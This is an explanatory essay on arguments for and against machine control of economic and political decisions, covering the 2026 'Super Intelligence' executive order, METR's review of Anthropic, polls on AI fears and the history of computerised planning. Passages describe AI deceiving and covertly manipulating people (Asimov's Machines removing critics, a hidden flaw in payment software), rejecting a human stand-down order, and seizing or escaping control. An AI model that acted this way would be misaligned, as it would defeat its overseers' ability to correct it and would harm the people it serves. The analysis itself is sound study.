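# Why superintelligence provokes fear: the arguments for and against machine control of economic and political decisions

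## What superintelligence and machine control mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field. Machine control means that a machine's output settles a decision, either because a law makes the output binding or because nobody in practice overrides it. Some people hope that a superintelligence in control would run economies and governments better than humans do, with fewer recessions and less corruption. Others fear such control. Some of them doubt that a machine could do the job, some expect it to do harm, and some would object even if it did the job perfectly.

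### The word and its two uses

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing outside chess. A machine that was only as good as the best living economist would not qualify either, because it would not greatly exceed human performance. In an earlier definition, from the late 1990s, Bostrom listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would surpass people. Wisdom and social skills probably matter most for politics, because a system could prove theorems that no human can prove and still misjudge what a treaty partner will accept. Both definitions describe a machine's abilities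 and leave its goals open.

The United States government now uses almost the same word for something else. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their reports, websites and letters. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text. For now the new term covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A program that forecasts a shop's sales would qualify. The order changes no statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains, but it requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition by late November 2026.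 Only Congress could enact that definition.

According to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, thinks the new usage exaggerates what current systems can do. It is also easy to misread. A report that a ministry now awards contracts with the help of "Super Intelligence" means only that the ministry uses some software. Researchers still use the one-word form, superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense.

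It is hard to say how far today's systems fall short of superintelligence in that sense. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* rates the newest models as extremely good at particular tasks and nowhere near superintelligence, but this is a journalist's judgment. The best recent measurement concerns something narrower, the speed at which AI helps to build better AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure on the company's own benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval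 of 1.5 to 2.8, and that human researchers remained in control, using the models mostly as assistants. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, since the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

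Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks least like governing. A central bank has to wait a year or two to learn whether it chose the right interest rate, and it may never find out, because oil prices and many other things will have changed too. People may never agree on whether a city gave a contract to the right builder. A doubled pace on benchmarks is therefore good evidence that the systems are changing quickly, but rather weak evidence of how well they would govern.

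### Four degrees of involvement

Control and intelligence can come apart. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula that matched the recent decisions of the US Federal Reserve fairly closely:

*i* = 2 + *π* + 0.5(*π* − 2) + 0.5*y*

Here *i* is the interest rate in per cent, *π* is inflation, and *y* is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its trend. With inflation at 4% and output 1% above trend, the formula gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5%. Taylor did not want central banks to follow it mechanically. But a parliament could pass a law requiring the central bank to set the rate the formula gives. The country would then have machine control of interest rates, even though a pocket calculator can do the calculation. Conversely, there would be no machine control if a superintelligence only answered questions and people often rejected its answers.

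How much control a machine has depends on its role in the decision. Two routine government decisions, setting the interest rate and awarding a public contract, illustrate four degrees of control.

| Degree | Interest rates | Public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The machine forecasts inflation and suggests a rate. The committee debates and votes as before. | The machine ranks the bids for a bridge. Officials read the bids and the ranking, then choose. |
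| Decision with human approval | The machine fixes a rate, which takes effect once the governor signs. | The machine names the winner. The contract binds once an official signs. |
| Delegated decision within limits | The machine may move the rate by up to a quarter of a percentage point a month. Larger moves go to the committee, which can withdraw the power. | The machine awards contracts below a fixed sum. Officials award the rest and can take the small ones back. |
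| Final authority | The machine's rate binds the central bank, and no committee, minister or court can reverse it. | The machine's award stands, and the losing bidder has nobody to appeal to. |

The default changes when people approve a machine's decisions instead of taking its advice. A committee that receives advice must still make up its own mind and vote before anything happens. A governor who receives a finished decision needs a reason to stop it, and she will want a good one if the machine has usually been right. She has a complete veto on paper, but if she signs every month within a minute of opening the file, the machine in effect sets the rate. That arrangement is machine control even if the statute calls it something else.

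An outsider can judge whether a governor has a working veto over a machine's decisions by asking whether she has the time and information to reach her own view, and whether her refusal would be final. The number of refusals is less useful, because a governor who never refuses may have checked the machine's reasoning each time and agreed with it, or may have stopped reading it. Advice can raise similar doubts. A finance minister may make every decision himself and still have little control over them if one system writes all his briefings and he has no other way of learning what is going on.

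The third degree is already machine control, though over a narrow range of decisions. Nobody reviews individual decisions within the limits, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what the limits are and who can change them. A limit of a quarter of a point a month still allows interest rates to change by three points in a year, which is enough to cause a recession, and a cap on the value of each contract doesn't limit the number of contracts.

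Final authority can still be limited or revoked. A court of last resort has final authority over the cases before it, but a legislature can change the law that the court applies or the powers that it holds. A machine's authority over interest rates might be final in the same sense, with no appeal against its decisions even though the arrangement itself could be repealed. Letting the machine decide whether the arrangement continues would be a much graver step. Proposals for machine government do not always make clear whether the machine would have that power too.

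### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

The four degrees describe who decides, but not everything people give up when they come to depend on machines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a distinction in 2026 that helps describe the rest. In a *decision handoff*, AI systems make the decisions, formally or in practice. In a *trust handoff*, AI systems could do people serious harm, and people rely on them not to.

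People can have to trust a machine without letting it make decisions, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that a central bank has an AI system write the software through which the country's banks pay one another. Engineers decide what the software should do, and the rate committee votes as it always has. But the system is skilled enough to hide a flaw that could halt payments nationwide and that none of the engineers would find. The bank still makes its own decisions, but it has to trust the system not to hide such a flaw. By contrast, a machine might buy a ministry's paper and printer ink from a short list of vetted firms, at prices that officials fixed in advance. The machine makes the decisions, since nobody reviews its choices, but the worst it can do is pick the slower of two paper suppliers, so no one has to rely on its good behaviour for anything that matters.

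Kokotajlo mostly has far larger cases in mind, taken from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he wrote with several colleagues. By September 2027 in that story, an AI company has a system that is designing its own successor and helping to guard the network it runs on. The company's leaders still give the orders, but if the system is disloyal, they have probably already lost control. One of the story's two endings shows a decision handoff in which humans still give formal approval. A human committee oversees a group of superintelligences that obey it. The machines negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee approves it because, whenever its members objected in the past, the machines explained the mistake and the members changed their minds.

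A country that reached either point would be deeply committed, but one reason to keep the two apart is that trustworthiness does not settle who should decide. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and make herself impossible to dismiss. Another would do neither and would follow every instruction, but she has a different appetite for risk and a different idea of what the charity is for. The board could trust the second candidate completely and still be right not to hire her.

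Decision handoffs and trust handoffs become less independent as the stakes rise. A machine that runs a country's economic policy can do serious harm by deliberately running it badly, so a large decision handoff nearly always brings a trust handoff. Officials avoided a trust handoff with the paper-and-ink machine only because they restricted what it could do and the sums were small.

Trust handoff seems to be a matter of degree with no clear threshold, which makes it hard to test a flat statement that a country has or has not handed over trust. The employees of almost any company could wreck it tomorrow if they all agreed to, but shareholders do not usually describe themselves as having staked everything on trust. Wages, laws and the unlikelihood of everyone agreeing provide most of the protection. Something similar might be true of AI systems, in which case it would matter a great deal whether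 one system occupied every sensitive post or many rival systems watched each other. The term is still useful for answering the common reassurance that humans will go on making all the important decisions, which could be true even in a country whose machines were able to ruin it.

Kokotajlo expects, though not confidently, that the people in charge of powerful AI will trust it too early, while the dangers still outweigh the benefits, and will then be too slow to hand over decisions, keeping humans in the loop long after they add little except delay. The second prediction assumes that a human is in the loop to improve the decision. If she is there because the decision is hers to make, delay is still a drawback to consider, but it does not show that she should step aside.

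### Three separate questions

Anyone proposing to give a machine more control over a decision therefore has to address whether it would decide better than the people who decide now, whether letting it decide would be safe, and whether it would have the right to decide.

Answering the first question means comparing the machine's decisions with people's, which requires a standard. For interest rates, a government often sets one, such as 2% inflation, and the machine's record can be compared with the rate-setting committee's. A bridge contract has no single standard, because a low price has to be weighed against local jobs and the builder's safety record, and people disagree about the weights. The second question is about how the machine would behave in untested situations and whether people could still correct it or switch it off. It includes failures of alignment, in which a system pursues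 something other than what the people it serves want or ought to get. The third question is about legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. Defenders of epistocracy, or rule by those most likely to decide correctly, tie that right closely to skill, while critics who worry about domination object to any power that people cannot check, even if it is used kindly.

Evidence that a machine decides better than officials doesn't settle whether giving it control is safe or why people should accept its decisions. Imagine that a city divides its school-building contracts at random for five years, with officials awarding half and a machine awarding the other half. The machine's schools cost a tenth less, open sooner and need fewer repairs. On that evidence it decides better, and the council proposes to let it award every contract, without appeal. The trial doesn't show that this would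 be safe, because officials could overrule the machine at any time during those five years and builders had little reason to study how it scored their bids. Both conditions would end when the proposal took effect. A parent who wanted the new school on her side of the river could also ask why the machine's choice should bind her. The council could show her the repair bills, but they wouldn't explain why the machine should have that authority.

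## What people say they fear

People who object to machine control often fear different things. Some fear that a superintelligence might kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of some other project. Some fear that people will survive, perhaps very comfortably, but that a machine will decide how they live. Many worry that machines will take away workers' bargaining power as well as their wages. A nurse who can strike has some influence over her hospital and the ministry that pays for it, and she loses that influence once machines can do her job. Others fear that the machine will do exactly as its owners say, and that the owners will use it to rule everyone else.

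A person can have one of these fears without the others. An engineer who is sure she can keep a superintelligence obedient has little reason to expect extinction, but she should be more worried about whoever gives it orders.

### The governing machine, 1948 to 1951

The two political fears, subjection to a machine and rule by the people who own one, are older than the term "artificial intelligence". In December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. The book, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, was about control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would collect data on production, markets and public opinion and calculate the probable course of events. He thought of politics as a game in the sense of John von Neumann's mathematical theory. With such a machine, the state would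 become the best-informed player and coordinate everyone else's decisions. Dubarle saw that this might make up for the failings of human brains in politics, but also that it might produce a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the statistical happiness of the masses. He thought such a state would be worse than hell for anyone with a clear mind. He did not expect the machine soon, because it would need too much data and human behaviour was too unstable to predict.

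In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machines themselves were far too crude to seize power. But that reassurance depended on how weak machines were in 1950, and by 1960 he was warning in the journal *Science* that if people build a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure they have given it the right purpose.

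In a talk from about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave almost no argument for this last step, which needs one because more capable machines would gain control only if people handed it over or the machines could take it. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

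Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is a harder case, because the machines in it govern well. Four great Machines run the world economy, and war and unemployment have ended. Then small faults appear, such as overproduction at a steel company and delays on a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines had allowed for disobedience and caused the faults themselves, each just large enough to remove an opponent from an influential job. They did this for humanity's good and kept it secret to spare people's pride. Byerley is appalled that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand.

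Calvin's answer has some merit, since nobody voted for the Great Depression. But the Machines identify their critics and move them to jobs where they can do no harm, which a slump cannot do. That makes them more like a very gentle secret police than like the weather. A reader who finds the story disturbing is objecting to domination, and efficient steel mills don't answer that objection.

### What the polls measured

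In the autumn of 2026 several pollsters asked Americans about these fears. The news organisation Politico commissioned the London firm Public First to ask about the destruction of humanity, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the American results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered both human survival and misuse. Its sample was 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette that covered superintelligence by name. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, presents the findings of Blue Rose Research, which asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success.

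| Pollster and sample | Subject of the question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico: 2,064 adults, online, 13–15 September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Blaze Media |
| The same | More advanced AI | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | Blaze Media |
| Quinnipiac: 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
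| The same | Which is the greater concern | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% autonomous AI agents | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Bryson Gillette: 1,000 registered voters, end of September | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed | Mousicos |
| The same | Control that humans would keep over it | 61% little or none | Mousicos |
| Blue Rose Research: just over 2,000 adults, published in November | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it | Teslo |
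| The same | Who should make major decisions | 68% want humans to make all of them | Teslo |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that about two-thirds of people are afraid. Politico's summary, quoted by Common Dreams, was that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day, but that figure includes everyone who called the risk moderate. The poll didn't define "moderate", which one person might take to mean a one in three chance and another a one in fifty chance. Quinnipiac's 73% measures concern, and people can be very concerned about a house fire without expecting one. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that when pollsters for the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 27% said yes. Fear may have grown over the summer,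 but the difference between 27% and 63% or 73% isn't evidence of that, because the polls asked different questions.

Politico's question about a pause has a different flaw, which is that it combines two opinions in one answer. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that respondents could agree either that AI is good enough now and should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Neither answer fits someone who thinks today's AI is mediocre but that building more advanced AI is too dangerous. Still, the results were similar across countries. Between 45% and 51% wanted a pause in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), which cites samples of over two thousand in each country.

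Bryson Gillette also questioned registered voters, while the other three firms in the table questioned adults. Registered voters are older on average, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that an October AP-NORC survey found people under 30 more worried about AI than people over 60. A sample of all adults might therefore have been somewhat more hostile to superintelligence, though the size of the difference is unknown. Bryson Gillette was also the only one of the four firms known to have given respondents a definition close to Bostrom's, AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Even the gap between the parties depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising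 quickly* (2026) found in the same month that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Some organisations that publish polls want a particular policy. A year earlier, Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 adults for a report published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The numbers can still be accurate, but a publisher's aims can influence which questions people get. For example, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. It is hard to see why anyone would refuse an off switch that has no downside. Quinnipiac also found 86% support for making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That result is more informative because respondents knew they might have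 to give something up.

The September polls followed public warnings by Anthropic employees and a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, so some of the alarm may fade, but the underlying worry is older. In 2023, 61% of American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as an existential threat, according to Business Insider. That September, 63% of respondents to a YouGov survey wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, as Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports. Few people have treated the issue as urgent, however. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's report named AI among their two most important issues, and most of those who thought extinction likely did not name it either.

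### The owners, the jobs and the good outcome

When Quinnipiac made people choose between the two dangers, more chose human misuse than AI acting on its own. YouGov asked 2,051 adults about each danger separately between 16 and 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. A large share of Americans must therefore have both fears, and Quinnipiac's question only showed which was stronger.

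Distrust of AI's owners probably explains part of the ranking. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports on a survey by the firm Data for Progress and a group that lobbies for AI regulation, which covered more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Roughly three in five thought AI was a threat to American democracy, and slightly more thought it could endanger human survival. Blue Rose Research concluded in an earlier study, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), that voters see AI as one more way for an elite to rig the economy against them.

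Many people fear that AI will take jobs, but fewer worry about losing their own. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year. Yet 69% of those with jobs were not especially worried about their own, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Some of them may be optimistic about themselves, but people can also consistently expect to keep their jobs and dislike what would happen to a country where most people had lost theirs.

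Blue Rose's November survey comes closest to Asimov's story. Respondents rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, and 65% also opposed a world without work, while only 20% welcomed one. Teslo takes this as a rejection of "AI gone right". She thinks people sense that in such a world they would lose the leverage that their labour and their place in institutions now give them, even if nobody died and everybody was well fed. If she is right, making AI safe would remove only some of the opposition to machine control.

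Her reading is plausible, but the poll can't establish it. Respondents who hear about a world run by superintelligent AI may picture the world they expect, with today's companies in charge, instead of the successful one the AI's makers have in mind. Only a question that stipulated success could separate the two. HotHardware mentions that Quinnipiac's March poll asked one about medicine, and 81% said they would want a human doctor involved in their care even if an AI system had proved more reliable. That is fairly good evidence that reliability alone doesn't satisfy people, although they could want a doctor involved and still let the machine make the diagnosis.

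### Voters who would seat an algorithm

Other surveys seem to show the opposite. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans would replace at least some of their politicians with artificial intelligence. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China, according to Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*. He says the idea appeals to people because human politicians get tired, lie and can take bribes, while an algorithm doesn't tire and is hard to bribe.

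Separating the countries resolves part of the contradiction. Most Americans did not support the idea in 2021 either, so the American majority against AI rule in 2026 is no great reversal. The puzzling majority was in Europe, and the question's wording contributed a good deal to it. The 2021 survey asked about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, and human members could outvote a few algorithmic ones. Saying yes was also an easy way for voters to express dissatisfaction with their current members. When the same university asked Europeans two years earlier whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, only about a quarter were in favour.

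Experiments suggest that people care how much the machine decides. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 Germans each read about one of three ways of setting the EU's budget: by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Respondents considered politicians alone the most democratic, but they rated the joint arrangement about as highly for its procedure and results. They tended to regard the AI alone as illegitimate. Many people may therefore want a machine to help with government but not to rule, and a survey can find a majority for or against AI in government depending on which of these it asks about.

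The human share in a decision may not have to be real to reassure people. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether to use a statistical model to forecast students' test scores. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could adjust them by ten percentile points or by two. Forecasting test scores is very different from governing, and the participants had only a small bonus at stake. But if voters react the same way, a governor who signs whatever the machine decides might be enough to reassure them, and public acceptance would be weak evidence that any human was in control.

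A simpler possible explanation is that Europeans have changed their minds since 2021, when most of them had never used a chatbot. Testing this would require asking a new sample the same question, preferably alongside one about giving the algorithm every seat.

### Whether the fear is misdirected

Some critics think the fear of a machine takeover mainly helps the people who spread it. Love (2016), in *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it flatters technologists, who get to feel like gods instead of advertising salesmen, and brings in money for researchers who study doomsday. He thought machines would threaten people only through human malice or carelessness. The true danger, in his view, was that people would fail to look after one another once machines had taken whole classes of jobs.

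Love's own example weakens his argument. He imagines an AI that controls the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. When a nuclear reactor melts down by accident and the power grid fails, the AI infers that a Soviet attack is under way. The president orders it to stand down, but it detects a tremor in his voice, concludes that somebody is coercing him, and launches the missiles. Love rightly calls this incompetence, not malice. But the machine had the authority to act and rejected a correction from the person who was supposed to be in charge of it. People who fear machine control can accept Love's example and object to the arrangement for that reason.

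James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in "The Politics of Superintelligence", a December 2025 essay in *Noema*, that talk of a coming superintelligence helps the companies trying to build it. He said it makes their product seem inevitable, makes them seem like the only people fit to manage it, and draws attention away from the harm that existing systems already do. Vox's report on the 2023 poll contains a similar complaint that the public debate is about how to control a superhuman machine, although a handful of chief executives have already decided for everyone that there should be one.

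This is a good reason to watch what companies ask for when they issue warnings, but it is weak evidence that the warnings are false, since a claim can be both convenient and true. Some of the warnings are also not very convenient for the companies. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who helps to lead Anthropic's alignment research and still works there, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Judging by the Quinnipiac figures, fear has not won the companies much trust, if that was its purpose.

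The CBS survey suggests that most people fear both the machine and its owners, contrary to the critics' further assumption that the first fear displaces the second. There is a practical reason to fear both. Suppose a government uses a superintelligence to run its police. Citizens then face the danger Wiener described, that some people will use machines to control others. If the machine ever stopped obeying, it would already be in charge of the police, which would make it harder to prevent the machine takeover that Turing described.

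People can hold these fears together, but the remedies can conflict. Restricting the most powerful systems to a few well-guarded companies makes it easier to switch one off, but also gives a few people the means to dominate everyone else. Releasing the systems to everyone spreads that power more widely, but then nobody can recall a dangerous one.

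## Could a machine calculate a plan for an economy?

If a government builds more hospitals, it needs more steel. The steelworks then need more coal, and the mines need more steel for their machinery. One popular argument for machine control starts from the number of such links:

1. Economic decisions depend on one another.
2. Human institutions can weigh only a few of the links.
3. A machine could weigh vastly more of them.
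4. So a machine would allocate resources better than human institutions do.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is less certain, because a market can respond to links that nobody in it knows about. A builder will use less steel when its price rises, whether or not he has heard about the coal. Even if all three premises are true, the machine would also need a sound objective and accurate information, which the economist Friedrich Hayek thought no single mind could have. But the third premise can be tested separately, by asking whether a machine given an objective and every figure it needs could work out a plan in time for anyone to use it.

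### Coal and steel

The basic method is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Planners first decide how much of each good should reach its final users. They then calculate how much each industry must make in total, given that industries use up one another's products:

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *d* is the list of final demands, *x* is the list of total (or "gross") outputs, and *A* is a table of input coefficients, each of which gives the amount of one good that goes into a unit of another. Take an economy with only two goods. A unit of coal requires 0.2 units of coal and 0.4 of steel, a unit of steel requires 0.3 of coal and 0.1 of steel, and people want 60 units of each. The equations are:

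coal = 0.2 × coal + 0.3 × steel + 60

steel = 0.4 × coal + 0.1 × steel + 60

The solution is 120 units of each.

| Good | Used to make coal | Used to make steel | Final demand | Gross output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24 | 36 | 60 | 120 |
| Steel | 48 | 12 | 60 | 120 |

Half of everything goes back into production. If people want 6 more units of coal, the mines have to produce 9 more, and the steelworks have to produce 4 more even though people don't want any more steel.

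A planner can also calculate the answer in rounds. Making 60 units of each good uses up 30 of each, making those 30 uses up 15, and so on. The total rises from 60 to 90 to 105, and reaches 119.94 after ten extra rounds. The added amounts shrink like this in any economy that can produce more than it uses up, which is why a computer can handle a very large table by repeating simple arithmetic.

The equation allows only one recipe for each good. If the steelworks could use less coal and more labour, somebody would have to choose between the recipes. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to make such choices in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. His method, now called linear programming, finds the best combination of activities when the objective and the limits are linear. It also gives each scarce input a *shadow price*, which is how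 much one more unit of that input would improve the result.

The number of possibilities is a poor guide to how hard such a problem is to solve. *Economic Networks* (2022) discusses the assignment problem, such as matching workers to jobs. In its example, a computer that tried every combination would need 2.5 × 10²⁰ years, even if it ran ten billion calculations in parallel. But the same problem can be written as a linear program, which a computer can solve without trying every combination.

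### From Mises to the electronic computer

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. If the state owned every mine and machine, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices, and planners could not tell which way of building a railway cost least. He allowed that a farmer could compare hunting with grazing in his head, but in a modern economy one man's mind "is too weak to grasp the importance" of any single one of the countless goods used in production. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, focus on this passage because it appeals to the limits of human minds, which a computer might not share. They are right about the passage, but Mises's point about missing prices would apply to any planner, however intelligent. Shadow prices are a possible answer, provided that the planner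 already has the figures needed to calculate them.

In 1936 and 1937, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to plan an economy without solving the equations on paper. A planning board would announce prices for machines and materials, and the managers of state firms would treat those prices as fixed and choose the cheapest methods. If factories asked for 1,200 lathes and only 1,000 existed, the board would raise the price of lathes until requests fell to 1,000. If lathes piled up, it would lower the price. Lange's scheme influenced economists, but no country adopted it as he described it.

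Lange later decided that the computer had made trial and error unnecessary. In "The Computer and the Market", an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, he said that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and asked, "So what's the trouble?" Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* quotes the passage as an example of socialist overconfidence. Lange's estimate of the time was optimistic. Solving a thousand equations by ordinary elimination takes about 670 million operations, and the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, which could do about three million a second, would have needed nearly four minutes, though that is still fast enough for a planner.

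The rest of the essay is more cautious. Lange thought planners should leave some economic problems to the market because they were too complex for any computer or would need one that cost too much. He also expected socialist countries to keep selling consumer goods through markets. He thought the computer's special task was planning long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and a large investment changes those conditions.

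Lange also called the market a computing device, though a slow one prone to booms and slumps. This casts doubt on the second premise of the argument from the number of variables. A planning machine would have to outperform the combined adjustments of millions of buyers and sellers, which is much harder than outperforming a committee that calculates by hand.

### What the Soviet Union and Chile built

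The Soviet Union already planned its economy and had the mathematics to calculate a plan. In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network for managing the economy, later known as OGAS. It would have connected a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and some 20,000 terminals in workplaces. In 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full network. The finance minister had opposed it, partly because it would have strengthened a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration. Ministries and factories then built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. OGAS therefore never calculated a national plan.

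Linear programming had a similar fate in Soviet planning. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) concludes that planners could not have applied it without deeply reforming Soviet economics and their own practices, which was hardly possible at the time. *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007) goes further and blames an economic system "organically unable to accept any innovations". That seems too sweeping, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, though ministries understandably disliked a program that might do part of their job.

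Chile attempted something more modest from 1971 to 1973, when Salvador Allende's government worked with the British cybernetician Stafford Beer on Project Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer compared them with the expected range and flagged unusual changes. A factory's managers had some time to fix a problem before the alert went to anyone above them. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find shortages and direct the trucks still running. General Augusto Pinochet's coup in September 1973 ended the government and the unfinished project. Cybersyn reported problems and left the decisions to people, so it gave advice, the lowest of the four degrees of machine involvement. It never calculated a plan for the whole economy, though Mises Wire presents it as Lange's idea put into practice.

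Both projects ended for political reasons before anyone could find out whether a machine could calculate a plan for an economy, so neither is good evidence for or against the idea.

### What the calculation costs

In 1983 the economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet economy at 12 million. He also quoted a Soviet economist's estimate that the world's entire population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan alone. In his 1990 paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott replied that the difficulty depended on how one set up the problem. A full table of how much of each product goes into making every other would have filled about 10¹⁵ bytes for the Soviet Union, and the memory to hold it would have cost more than 100 billion dollars, though a few dozen modern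 disks would hold it. But almost every entry in such a table is zero, because each product directly requires only a small share of the others, as bread requires flour and an oven. If a million products each need about a hundred direct inputs, the computer needs to store only a hundred million entries instead of a trillion.

Cockshott's program starts by dividing the available stocks among industries at random. For each industry, it finds the input that runs out first and moves whatever the industry cannot use into a common reserve. It then compares each product's output with the target, penalizing a shortfall much more heavily than an equal surplus. It gives the reserve to the industries that are furthest behind, takes resources from those that are furthest ahead, and repeats the process until the gains become small. He estimated that a million products would require between 10 billion and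 100 billion steps. The fastest computers of the time performed several billion operations a second, so the calculation would have taken less than a minute.

The program finds a good plan, though not necessarily the best one. When Cockshott tested it on randomly generated economies, the first version settled on plans that left resources idle, so he added random disturbances to keep it from settling too early. He assumed that each industry combined its inputs in fixed proportions and that planners began with a list of the outputs they wanted.

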